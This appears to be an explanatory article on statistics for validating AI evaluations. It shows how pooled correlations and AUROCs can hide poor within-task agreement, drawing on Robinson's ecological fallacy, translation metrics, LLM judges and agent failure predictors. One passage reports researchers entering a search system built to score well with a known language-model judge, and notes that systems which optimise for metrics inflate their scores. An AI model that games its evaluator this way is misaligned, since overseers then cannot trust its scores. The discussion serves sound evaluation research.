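# How aggregate agreement between predictions and outcomes can hide instance-level failure in AI evaluations

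## Agreement between averages and agreement on single cases

An AI evaluation measures what an AI system does, such as how often it completes a task, how good its answers are, or how often it produces something harmful. Many evaluations rely on predictions as well as measurements. For example, a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) grades another model's answers to predict the grades a human expert would give. A statistical model estimates a software agent's chance of finishing a job before the agent attempts it. Researchers have a language model answer a survey to predict what a real person would say. Before anyone relies on such predictions, somebody has to validate them by checking them against real outcomes.

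Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, describes correlation as the common way to evaluate language models that act as judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, found correlations from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, across 13 studies that compared such a judge's scores with expert ratings. *GENIUS* (2026), a test suite for image generation, reports correlations of 0.963 and 0.966 between automated scores and expert ratings, each computed over all the samples from one of two image generators. It concludes from these correlations, and from small errors on its 0-to-2 scale, that the automated judge is a reliable alternative to human evaluation.

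A correlation of 0.96 over all samples can arise in at least two ways. The automated score may rise and fall with the quality of each image. Or some prompts may be easier than others and get high scores from every evaluator, while the automated score carries little information about which of two images for the same prompt is better.

### Instances and units

An *instance* is the single case a prediction is about, such as one run of an agent, one answer, one conversation or one person. A *unit* is a group of instances that an evaluator averages, such as those from one task, category of question, prompt or whole AI system.

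Suppose an agent attempts 50 programming tasks, 20 times each, and a predictor gives every attempt a probability of success. An evaluator can measure *aggregate agreement* by averaging the predictions and outcomes for each task and comparing the 50 pairs of averages. The evaluator can also compute a *pooled statistic*, such as a correlation across all 1,000 attempts that ignores which task each attempt belongs to. To measure *within-unit agreement*, the evaluator checks whether the successful attempts at a single task had higher predictions than the failed ones. A user needs aggregate agreement to decide which tasks to give the agent, but needs within-unit agreement to decide whether to trust one finished attempt.

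Psychologists face the same distinction when they measure people more than once. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, warn that an ordinary correlation on pooled or averaged data can mislead, because the pattern between participants may differ from that within each participant. They instead estimate a single slope shared by all participants, after adjusting for differences in their levels.

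### Correlation, calibration and discrimination

The *covariance* of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their own means. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and low together. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the *Pearson correlation*, r, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how close the plotted points are to a straight line. *Rank correlation*, usually Spearman's, is the same calculation applied to ranks instead of values, so it measures how closely the two quantities agree on the order of cases.

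Halving every prediction, or adding ten points to each, leaves both correlations unchanged, so neither coefficient measures whether the predicted values match the actual ones. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) compared several ways of prompting a language model to score manuscripts. The standard condition produced the highest rank correlation, 0.423, but also larger absolute deviations. Another prompt reduced the mean divergence to 0.052, but its rank correlation was only 0.321. The best prompt therefore depends on whether one needs to rank the manuscripts correctly or give scores at the right level.

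When the outcome is yes or no and the prediction is a probability, statisticians separate the same two properties under other names. *Calibration* concerns level. Among the cases to which a forecaster gives 70%, the event should happen in 70%. The weakest version, calibration-in-the-large, compares only the average prediction with the average outcome, as *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* defines it. *Discrimination* concerns order, meaning whether cases where the event happens get higher scores than cases where it does not. The standard measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Perioperative risk scores*, a guide for anaesthetists, explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Ties count as half. Guessing gives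 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0.

A predictor can have good discrimination but poor calibration, or the reverse. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives the example of a model that predicts risks of 7% and 1% for two patients whose true risks are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the patients correctly but understates both risks by a factor of ten. A model that gives everyone the population average is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) treats discrimination and calibration as separate domains. It notes that researchers report discrimination more often, although poor calibration leads doctors to treat too many patients or too few.

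These definitions don't specify a unit of analysis. An evaluator can compute a correlation, a calibration curve or an AUROC on instances pooled across tasks or within a single task, and the results can differ widely.

### How a pooled correlation splits in two

Call the predicted score S, the outcome Y and the unit U. Take one run of an agent. Its score differs from the overall average score partly because its task has a higher or lower average than other tasks, and partly because the run itself scores above or below the average of its own task. The run's outcome splits the same way. Now multiply the score's deviation by the outcome's deviation and average over all runs. The products that mix a task-level deviation with a run-level deviation cancel, because the runs' deviations from their own task's average add up to zero. What remains is the law of total covariance:

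cov(S, Y) = cov(E[S | U], E[Y | U]) + E[cov(S, Y | U)]

The term cov(E[S | U], E[Y | U]) is the covariance across units between the average score, E[S | U], and the average outcome, E[Y | U]. The other term, E[cov(S, Y | U)], is the covariance between score and outcome among instances of the same unit, averaged over units in proportion to their size.

With S in place of Y, the law splits the variance of S into a part between units and a part within them. The share between units is ηS² (eta squared), and ηY² is the corresponding share for the outcomes. ηS² is 1 if every run of a task gets the same score and 0 if all tasks have the same average score. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two language-model judges score the same answers 50 times. Across 29 questions, 55.3% of the variance in scores lay between questions, which gives an ηS² of 0.553. The remaining 44.7% was random variation in the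 judges' scores for identical material, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points within a question. A single score therefore had a 95% margin of error of 1.2 points either way, while the competing responses differed on average by 0.19 to 0.36 points.

Dividing the law of total covariance by the standard deviations of S and Y turns it into a statement about correlations:

r = ηS·ηY·r(between) + √((1−ηS²)(1−ηY²))·r(within)

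The r on the left is the pooled correlation over all instances. The first correlation on the right, r(between), is the correlation between the units' average scores and average outcomes, weighted by unit size. The second, r(within), is the correlation between the instances' score and outcome deviations from their own unit's averages, pooled across units. It resembles an average of the units' separate correlations, except that units with more internal variation count for more. The multiplier on r(between) is large when both scores and outcomes vary mainly between units, and the multiplier on r(within) is large when both vary mainly within units.

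*A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026) proves the identity for data that geographers average over zones on a map. It gives an example in which only 10% of each variable's variance lies between zones, the zone averages correlate at 0.9, and the correlation within zones is 0.1. The pooled correlation is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, but someone who saw only the zone averages would report 0.9.

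The identity is exact for Pearson correlations. For rank correlations, *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations* (Tu, Li and Shepherd, 2024) derives an approximation of the same form. When half the variation in ranks lies between clusters, the between-cluster and within-cluster correlations contribute equally to the pooled correlation. When nearly all of the variation lies between clusters, the pooled correlation depends almost entirely on the between-cluster one.

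That last situation is the most worrying for evaluators. A predictor that has learned little besides which tasks are hard gives scores that vary a lot between tasks but very little between runs of the same task. Its ηS² is close to 1, so the multiplier on r(within) is close to zero. The pooled correlation therefore depends very little on how the predictor orders runs of the same task, and that order can even be the reverse of the true one.

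### Three tasks, thirty runs

In an invented example, an agent attempts three tasks ten times each and succeeds 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. A predictor scores every run.

| Task | Successful runs | Failed runs | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 runs, each scored 0.89 | 1 run, scored 0.99 | 0.90 | 90% |
| B | 5 runs, each scored 0.45 | 5 runs, each scored 0.55 | 0.50 | 50% |
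| C | 1 run, scored 0.01 | 9 runs, each scored 0.11 | 0.10 | 10% |

Task A's average score is (9 × 0.89 + 0.99) / 10 = 0.90, and the same calculation applies to the other two tasks. All three averages equal the success rates exactly, which is a closer match than a correlation of 1 requires. But within each task, the failed runs score 0.10 higher than the successful ones, so the correlation is −1 and the AUROC is 0.

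For the pooled correlation, begin with the outcomes. Fifteen of the thirty runs succeed, so the variance of the outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The task success rates lie 0.4 above the overall rate, level with it and 0.4 below it, and the mean of the squared distances is 0.1067. The share of outcome variance between tasks is therefore 0.1067 / 0.25, or 0.427. The scores have the same between-task variance, because they have the same averages, but inside tasks they barely move: their within-task variance is 0.0014. That makes ηS² equal to 0.987. Then

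r = √0.987 × √0.427 × 1 + √(0.0133 × 0.5733) × (−1) = 0.649 − 0.087 = 0.56

A perfectly inverted ranking of the runs has cost the predictor less than a tenth of a point of correlation.

The pooled AUROC is the fraction of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher score. Fifteen successes and fifteen failures make 225 pairs. Each of the nine successes at 0.89 outscores every failure except the one at 0.99, which gives 9 × 14 = 126 correct pairs. Each of the five successes at 0.45 outscores the nine failures at 0.11, which adds 45. The success at 0.01 outscores no failures. The total is 171 out of 225, or 0.76, which many people would call respectable. However, the predictor correctly ranks 94% of the 182 pairs that compare runs of different tasks and none of the 43 that compare runs of the same task.

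Calibration can also look fine. A calibration plot that sorts the scores into three wide bins (below a third, the middle third, above two thirds) would put all three points exactly on the diagonal. But the actual scores are badly wrong, since the only run given a 99% chance of success fails and every run given a 45% chance succeeds.

A second predictor reverses the order within each task but keeps the task averages. It gives successful runs 0.91, 0.55 and 0.19 and failed runs 0.81, 0.45 and 0.09, so it ranks the runs of each task perfectly. Because the task averages are identical, comparing them cannot separate the two predictors. The pooled correlation rises from 0.56 to 0.74 and the pooled AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95, but an evaluator who saw only the first predictor's 0.56 or 0.76 could not tell that it ranked the runs within each task in reverse.

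How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. A manager who uses them to decide which of the three tasks to automate will choose correctly with either predictor. An engineer who runs Task B ten times and keeps the five runs with the highest scores will keep all five failures if the scores come from the predictor in the table. The example is exaggerated for clarity, since real predictors seldom rank runs in exactly the reverse order. A within-task correlation near zero is more common, and the pooled figures would hide that too. A forecaster who knew only each task's success rate and gave every run that rate as its score would get a pooled correlation of 0.65 and an AUROC of 0.86.

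### Robinson and the 1930 census

Sociologists had this problem long before AI evaluation. In the first half of the twentieth century, they often knew what percentage of a county's people were poor, foreign-born or delinquent, but had no records showing which individuals were, so they correlated the percentages. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson called the result an *ecological correlation*, a correlation between group averages rather than between individuals. He listed well-known studies of voting, crime and birth rates that depended on such correlations, and said that the real purpose of each was to learn about individuals.

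The 1930 United States census counted illiterate people by race, so Robinson could directly compare the correlation across individuals with the correlations across regions. Among people aged ten and over, about 16% of Black Americans and 3% of white Americans were illiterate. Robinson computed the correlation between race and illiteracy person by person, then from the percentages for the 48 states, and then from those for the Census Bureau's nine geographic divisions. He did the same for foreign birth and illiteracy.

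| Correlation with illiteracy | Persons | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The correlation of 0.946 has the same sign as the individual one but is between four and five times as large. For birthplace, the sign reverses. Foreign-born people were more likely to be illiterate than native-born people, roughly 10% against 3%, but places with more immigrants had less illiteracy because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was literate. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data, and corrected the state correlation for birthplace from −0.53 to −0.46, which is still negative. *Elliptical Insights* (2013), a geometric treatment of statistical methods, uses the name Robinson's paradox for cases where the slope between groups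 and the slope within groups have opposite signs. In the closely related Simpson's paradox, an association in pooled data vanishes or reverses inside every group.

A two-by-two table shows why the figures can differ so much. The percentage of a state's people who are Black and the percentage who are illiterate come from the table's row and column totals. The individual correlation depends on the four cells inside, and many different sets of cells fit the same totals. *Regression in Voting Research*, a set of teaching notes, gives a small example with three communities. In these communities, 25%, 50% and 75% of people vote Republican, and the same percentages earn over $50,000. The correlation across communities is 1.00, but the correlation among individuals could still be −0.33.

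Robinson also used the between/within identity, solved for the ecological correlation r(between), to explain why coarser areas give larger correlations. Merging states into divisions moves variation from between areas to inside them, so ηS and ηY fall while the correlation over persons stays the same. For the identity to hold, r(between) has to rise. The within-area correlation also tends to rise, which lowers r(between), but Robinson judged that effect to be weaker. An evaluator who groups 200 prompts into eight categories before correlating should expect a similar increase. The correlation also depends on where the boundaries are drawn. In a simulated map that Huang uses, with a fine-scale correlation of 0.35, different ways of joining the same 400 small areas into 20 connected zones gave correlations from −0.95 to +1.00.

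Robinson concluded that ecological correlations cannot substitute for individual ones. The two can be equal only if the correlation within areas is at least as large as the correlation over the whole population, which Robinson thought practically never happened. The article does not contain the phrase "ecological fallacy", the usual name for inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages. Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, in a passage quoted in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (Gelman, 2011), write that Selvin gave the fallacy this name in 1958 and that the psychologist E. L. Thorndike had already made the underlying point in 1939.

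The group correlation in the census study reflects real differences between places, and so does much of the individual correlation. Robinson printed the counts for four of the nine divisions, all in the North and on the Pacific coast. Within each of the four, the correlation between race and illiteracy works out at under 0.04. About 4% of Black residents there were illiterate, against about 19% in the other five divisions, which include the South. *Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) reached a similar conclusion by fitting a model of both individuals and states to the 1930 data. The racial and national make-up of the states could not account for the differences in illiteracy between them. State laws that segregated schools had strong effects, most of all on Black illiteracy, and allowing for differences between states considerably weakened the individual-level associations.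 The paper calls the opposite error, ignoring the group when explaining the individual, the individualistic fallacy.

People who evaluate AI systems have drawn different conclusions from the same algebra. Some think the aggregate is the right thing to validate, because the decisions at stake are about tasks, systems and populations, and single outcomes are too noisy to judge anything by. Others want agreement within each unit, because a prediction about one run or one person has to be informative about that run or person. Still others would stop using correlations and score the forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability.

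## The case for validating at the level of the aggregate

Many people who use an evaluation need an average. A retailer with ten million product descriptions to translate will pick one system for the whole job, so it needs to know which system translates better on average. A laboratory that asks how often its model will give dangerous advice wants a rate, and a pollster who replaces respondents with a language model wants a percentage. Because none of them acts on a single case, supporters of aggregate validation consider a prediction good enough if the predicted averages match the observed ones. They also distrust checks on individual cases, because two readers often disagree about the same pair of translations. Even an excellent metric will therefore look poor when an evaluator checks it against one reader's verdict on one pair.

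### Why averaging helps

Suppose several AI systems answer the same questions, and every answer gets a score M from an automatic metric and a score H from a human. Each score is the sum of the system's overall quality, q, and an error:

M = q + e and H = q + f

The errors e and f vary from answer to answer and are independent of each other and of q. Let M and H each have a variance of 1, with 0.02 coming from differences in q between systems and 0.98 from error. Because the errors are independent, the covariance of M and H equals the variance of q, which is 0.02. Both standard deviations are 1, so the correlation across single answers is also 0.02, which is too weak to see in a scatter plot.

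Now average each system's scores over n questions. The quality q is the same for all of a system's answers, so averaging leaves it alone. The errors partly cancel, and their variance falls from 0.98 to 0.98/n. The correlation between the systems' average scores is therefore

r(means) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98/n)

With 10 questions this gives 0.17, with 100 it gives 0.67, and with 500 it gives 0.02 / 0.02196, or 0.91. The between/within identity is consistent with this. Even a perfect correlation between systems adds only 0.02 to the pooled correlation when about 2% of the variance lies between systems.

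The correlation rises from 0.02 to 0.91 because each score contains a little evidence about its system, and 500 of them together contain a lot. Pollsters rely on the same fact when they estimate a national vote from a thousand people without being able to predict how the next person will vote. Suppose two systems differ in quality by one standard deviation of q, and the errors are normally distributed. On a single question, the metric gives the better system the higher score 54% of the time, which is barely better than chance. Averaged over 500 questions, it does so 99% of the time. An evaluator who rejected the metric because of its correlation of 0.02 would lose a very reliable way to choose between these two systems.

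Averaging only removes errors that vary from answer to answer. Suppose 0.02 of the metric's variance comes instead from a bias that raises or lowers all of a system's scores by the same amount, regardless of quality. The correlation across single answers is still 0.02, because neither the covariance nor the total variance has changed. But the correlation between averages over 500 questions drops to 0.66, and it cannot exceed 0.71 however many questions are added. Perhaps the best argument for the aggregate view is that comparing system averages can reveal a bias that ruins a ranking but leaves the single-answer correlation unchanged.

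### How wrong a judge can be

A language-model judge can make many mistakes and still rank systems correctly, provided that it makes them at the same rate for every system. Let p be the share of a system's answers that are correct. The judge accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The share of the system's answers that it accepts is then

accepted share = f + (t − f) × p

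If the judge accepts right answers at a higher rate (t) than wrong ones (f), and both rates are the same for every system, then a system that is right more often (higher p) always has a higher accepted share. With t = 0.7 and f = 0.4, for example, the judge is wrong about roughly a third of answers. It still ranks two systems correctly, accepting 58% of the answers from one that is right 60% of the time and 55% from one that is right 50% of the time. But if the judge is slightly more lenient towards the weaker system alone, accepting half of its wrong answers, that system's accepted share rises to 60% and the order reverses.

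*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that this kind of constancy is enough to identify the true ranking when scores have two levels, but not when they have three or more. For example, suppose answers are worth 0, 1 or 2 points. The judge always scores 0-point and 2-point answers correctly, but it gives 1-point answers a 0 four times out of five and scores them correctly otherwise. A system whose answers are all worth 1 point has a true average of 1 and a judged average of 0.2. Another system gives 55% 0-point answers and 45% 2-point answers, so its true and judged averages are both 0.9. The judge applies the same rule to both systems but ranks them in the wrong order.

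### Two decades of translation metrics

Machine translation researchers have relied on aggregate validation for longer than most. In 2002, Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU, which measures how many of a translation's short word sequences also occur in a human translation and penalises translations that are too short. They compared BLEU scores with human ratings for three machine systems and two human translators, and reported correlations of 0.99 with readers who knew only English and 0.96 with bilingual readers. BLEU became the field's standard metric. But with only five data points, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.96 runs from 0.51 to almost 1. Including human translators also widened the range of quality, which tends to raise correlations.

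Since 2007, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has tested metrics every year against human ratings of the systems that research groups and companies enter. For the 2019 round, annotators rated translations on a slider from 0 to 100, and the organisers averaged about 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system for most languages. Metrics that use a human reference translation generally correlated with these averages at more than 0.8. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) repeated the calculation without outliers, the systems whose human scores were very far from the median. Removing the two outliers among the 22 English–German systems lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81. For YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation with the source text rather than a reference, the correlation fell from 0.92 to −0.01.

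Almost any metric can separate a terrible system from the rest, and the Pearson correlation gives most weight to the points furthest from the mean. One or two very bad systems can therefore produce a high correlation on their own. An outlier can also lower the correlation. For English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a high score to a poor system, and its correlation was −0.77 when that system was included and 0.13 when it was excluded.

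Mathur and colleagues then examined how well BLEU supports the decision researchers usually make, whether one system beats another. Published papers typically reported gains of one or two BLEU points, but human raters judged a difference of that size to be a real improvement only about half the time. Even among pairs of systems three to five points apart, raters found no significant difference in about a quarter.

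From 2021 to 2023, WMT used *pairwise accuracy*, the share of system pairs for which the metric and the human ratings agree on the better system. An outlier can affect only the pairs it belongs to, but a pair that humans can barely separate counts as much as an obvious one. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) reports that WMT made *soft pairwise accuracy* its official system-level measure in 2024. This measure uses p-values, which indicate how strongly the data support ranking one system above the other. The organisers compute one p-value from the human ratings and one from the metric, and the pair's score is 1 minus the difference between them. A metric therefore loses credit if it clearly separates two systems that humans consider equal.

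Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, used soft pairwise accuracy for systems and a separate measure for segments, the individual passages of text. For segments, they measured within-passage agreement by comparing only translations of the same passage and counting how often the metric and the human agreed on which was better or that both were equally good. The table gives averages over 14 language pairs, most with around 20 translation systems.

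| Metric | What it reads | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | source and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | source and translation | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | translation and human reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| Sentinel-cand (control) | translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src (control) | source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The order of the metrics can be compared across columns, but the drop from 0.849 to 0.489 has no meaning by itself because the columns use different scales. GPT-4.1 was the best of 48 entries at ranking systems, but on single passages, or segments, it did slightly worse than a control metric that never saw the source text. YiSi-1, an older method that compares word meanings with those in a human reference, led on segments. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well the older metrics did, and suggested that the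 use of fewer, longer and harder passages might be part of the reason. *PEAR* (2026) reprints 2024 results that show a smaller reversal. CometKiwi-XXL scored higher than MetricX-24-Hybrid-QE-XXL on systems (85.4 to 84.9) but lower on segments (55.2 to 58.0).

None of this counts against the aggregate view. The retailer should use GPT-4.1 to choose a translation system and can ignore its segment score. An editor deciding which passages need correction has a different problem, which the 2026 WMT evaluation treats as a separate task, detecting error-free segments. Costs are also changing. The findings paper listed in the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page is subtitled *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*.

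### Leaderboards and language-model judges

Chatbot developers adopted the same method of validation. Their human reference is usually Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a strength s for each chatbot, such that chatbot i beats chatbot j with probability exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)). Because votes are slow and expensive to collect, developers built automatic substitutes. AlpacaEval has a language model compare a chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed reference chatbot, and reports how often the chatbot wins. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) lists the correlations with Chatbot Arena that the developers offered as evidence, which are a rank correlation of 0.98 for AlpacaEval and Pearson correlations of 0.95 for WildBench and 0.91 for Arena-Hard.

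Each of those figures comes from validating one leaderboard with one judge. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 judges, each a combination of a model and a way of asking it for a score. All 48 scored the answers of 63 systems to the same 500 prompts, and the paper compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's using Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The best judge reached 0.83, so it put more than 90% of pairs in the same order as Chatbot Arena. A reward model (a model trained to score answers) with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82.

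Judges that did better on RewardBench, which tests choosing between single answers, did not always rank systems better. Gera and colleagues warn that some reward models may be overfitted to RewardBench, but they also found that uneven bias was a cause. The more a judge's bias varied from system to system, the worse it ranked them (r = −0.56). Humans ranked one version of GPT-4 27th, but its median rank across the judges was 38th. Some judges also exaggerated the gaps between systems, preferring the stronger of two systems more than 90% of the time when humans preferred it about 80% of the time. Those win rates are overconfident as forecasts of single votes, but judges that exaggerated tended to rank systems better (r = 0.55), and exaggerated win rates can separate two systems with fewer answers.

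Han and Kim's *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) is the most direct recent test. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems, each with a human vote, and had five language models judge every comparison with the responses in both orders. Before collecting the results, they registered the prediction that agreement would be low on single votes but high on rankings, with a median τ above 0.8. In the table, Cohen's κ measures agreement with single votes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how many of the 23 system pairs with a clear human preference had samples of at most 100 verdicts that reliably favored the same system as the human votes.

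| Judge | κ, single votes | τ, system ranking | Pairs settled, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 |

The results for Flash-Lite and Haiku are close to what the averaging argument predicts. Both agreed poorly with single votes, yet 25 verdicts were enough to settle 22 of the 23 pairs. Human votes needed samples of 50 or more for eight pairs, so the two judges were less noisy than individual voters. More verdicts did not solve the problem for the other three judges. Luna scored Anthropic's systems far higher than the voters did, an error that doesn't average out. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its poor result. The median τ was 0.67, so the prediction about rankings failed.

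The judges are in the same order in the first two columns. With only five judges this may be luck, but it suggests that agreement on single votes can help identify a good judge even when all the values are low. Having another model repeat the evaluation was a weaker check. Flash-Lite and Haiku reached the same wrong conclusion about the one pair they missed. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them removed most of Luna's errors, but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs.

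Results from other fields are just as mixed. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German, replacing the judge raised or lowered the scores but preserved the order of 12 systems, although the main judge's correlation with human graders on 15 individual solutions was only 0.64. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, the rank correlation between judges and human panels was typically 0.35 or less, and changing the judge often reordered the models. Agreement among judges can also come from a shared bias. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) tested search systems, including "oracle" rankers deliberately worsened by controlled amounts. Some of these oracle rankers were still better than every ranker based on a language model, but the language-model judges ranked them below all the language-model rankers.

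### Few systems and close pairs

Adding test questions reduces the noise in each system's average, but the correlation is still calculated over the same number of systems. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) analyses WMT data from 2023 and 2024, which contain 557 to 1,976 segments per language pair but only 12 to 26 systems. A correlation of 0.9 over 12 systems has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.67 to 0.97, however many sentences each system translated. With nine systems, Han and Kim could not tell from the rankings alone whether a judge's disagreements with voters were random or systematic. They had to look at the scores for each company's systems to find the bias.

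The systems in a validation study also tend to differ more than those a developer wants to compare, which are usually two versions of the same model with slightly different training. Xu and colleagues therefore recalculated Kendall's τ using only pairs with similar scores. For the current version of AlpacaEval, τ was 0.869 over all pairs but 0.196 over pairs less than 2 points apart, roughly the size of improvement that recent papers report. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs in the right order fell from 93% to 60%. For Arena-Hard, τ fell from 0.773 to 0.207 with the same cutoff.

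Some of this fall is unavoidable. In the example with 500 questions, the unbiased metric correctly orders 99% of pairs whose members differ in quality by one standard deviation, but only 67% of pairs whose members differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. Ordering 99% of the closer pairs correctly would take 12,500 questions. A low τ among close pairs therefore doesn't prove that AlpacaEval is biased, but it does mean that a correlation of 0.98 over all chatbots cannot justify a claim that a new training method gained 2 points.

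A metric's good correlation can also stop holding once developers build the metric into their systems, because those systems differ from the ones on which it was validated. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose among them. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems that optimise for metrics, the system-level score of COMET-22, a metric trained on human ratings, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while that of YiSi-1 hardly changed. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate demonstration at a 2024 search competition. Two researchers who knew which language-model judge the organisers were using entered a system that sorted its results by that judge's output, and it scored well.

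The choice of average matters too. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, Thomas and colleagues found that results of the same kind of A/B test differed by 20% depending on whether the analysts averaged over interactions, sessions or people. They recommend checking whether an evaluation can detect small differences by making a working system worse on purpose. They have disabled or weakened search features such as spelling correction and synonym handling, then checked whether the evaluation scored the damaged version lower. The evaluator then knows which version is better without asking human raters, and can often choose how large the difference is.

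## The case for testing predictions within the same task

A coding agent can work for an hour on a bug that it will never fix. If a monitor flagged the failing run after a few minutes, an engineer could stop it, start again or take over. Many research teams have trained predictors to estimate the risk of failure from an unfinished run, and they typically report a single AUROC over runs of many tasks. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) noted that these scores often lie between 0.85 and 0.94, and tested what accounts for them.

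The engineer has already chosen the task and started the agent, and now needs to know whether this run is going worse than other runs of the same task would. As the three-task example showed, a predictor can get a high pooled AUROC just by separating hard tasks from easy ones, without any information about how runs of the same task differ.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor uses no information about individual runs and assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every run of the easier task and 0.9 to every run of the harder one. Ten runs failed and ten succeeded, which makes 100 failure–success pairs. The predictor correctly orders the 81 pairs in which the failed run comes from the harder task and the successful run from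 the easier one. It wrongly orders the one pair in which this is reversed. The remaining 18 pairs compare runs of the same task, which have equal scores, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90 overall, but only 0.5 within either task, where every pair is tied.

### Pairs from the same task and pairs from different tasks

The same counting works for any predictor. Let λ be the share of failure–success pairs in which both runs come from the same task. The pooled AUROC is then a weighted average of two parts:

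pooled AUROC = λ × within-task AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-task AUROC

In the Django example, λ is 0.18, the within-task AUROC is 0.5, and the between-task AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988. The weighted average is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988, which gives 0.90 again.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, derives this identity for language models that solve maths problems and draws two conclusions. First, a predictor that sees only the question must give every attempt at that question the same score. All its within-task pairs are therefore ties, and its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5 however well it predicts difficulty. Second, in the standard experimental design, with one attempt per task, no two runs share a task. λ is therefore zero and the pooled AUROC consists entirely of comparisons between tasks, so difficulty alone could produce even a high value.

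Repeating each task doesn't change the pooled AUROC much. If each of T tasks has the same number of runs, λ, the share of pairs that come from the same task, is (1 − ηY²)/T, where ηY² is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between tasks. With 500 tasks and two thirds of the variance between them, λ is less than 7 in 10,000. Adding tasks to a benchmark therefore makes the pooled AUROC less sensitive to the predicted order of runs within a task. The weight on the within-task part of the pooled correlation, however, does not depend on the number of tasks.

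Run-level information can raise the pooled score even when λ is tiny, because a predictor that detects bad runs can also order more of the between-task pairs correctly. But an evaluator who sees only a pooled score of 0.85 cannot tell whether it comes from information about the tasks or about the individual runs.

### Predicting an answer from its first tokens

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. Several teams have trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict partway through whether the answer will be correct. They report AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, in some cases after only four tokens (words or word fragments).

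Bulut tested how well a predictor could do without using the activations or the text. For 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems, Bulut scored each answer by the share of the other recorded attempts at the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score depended on a single result. The predictor's AUROC was 0.873, well inside the range that the probe papers report. On 64 graduate-level science questions with 256 attempts each by another model, the same method reached 0.917.

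These results show that difficulty could explain the published figures. To find out whether it does, Bulut rebuilt an experiment Joey David published in 2025, in which a probe reached 0.84 after four tokens. Bulut could also test the same probe within problems, using a public collection of 256 attempts by a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 at each of 128 maths problems. The within-problem column covers the 22 problems with enough of both right and wrong answers, and gives more weight to problems with more failures.

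| Tokens written | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The rebuilt probe matched the published result across problems but did no better than guessing within them. At four tokens, the 95% interval for the within-problem figure runs from 0.466 to 0.527. Weighting by pairs, as the identity does, gives 0.515, also indistinguishable from chance. The two columns use different samples because the pooled one takes eight attempts at every problem, but the 22 problems contain 94% of all the failures in the collection.

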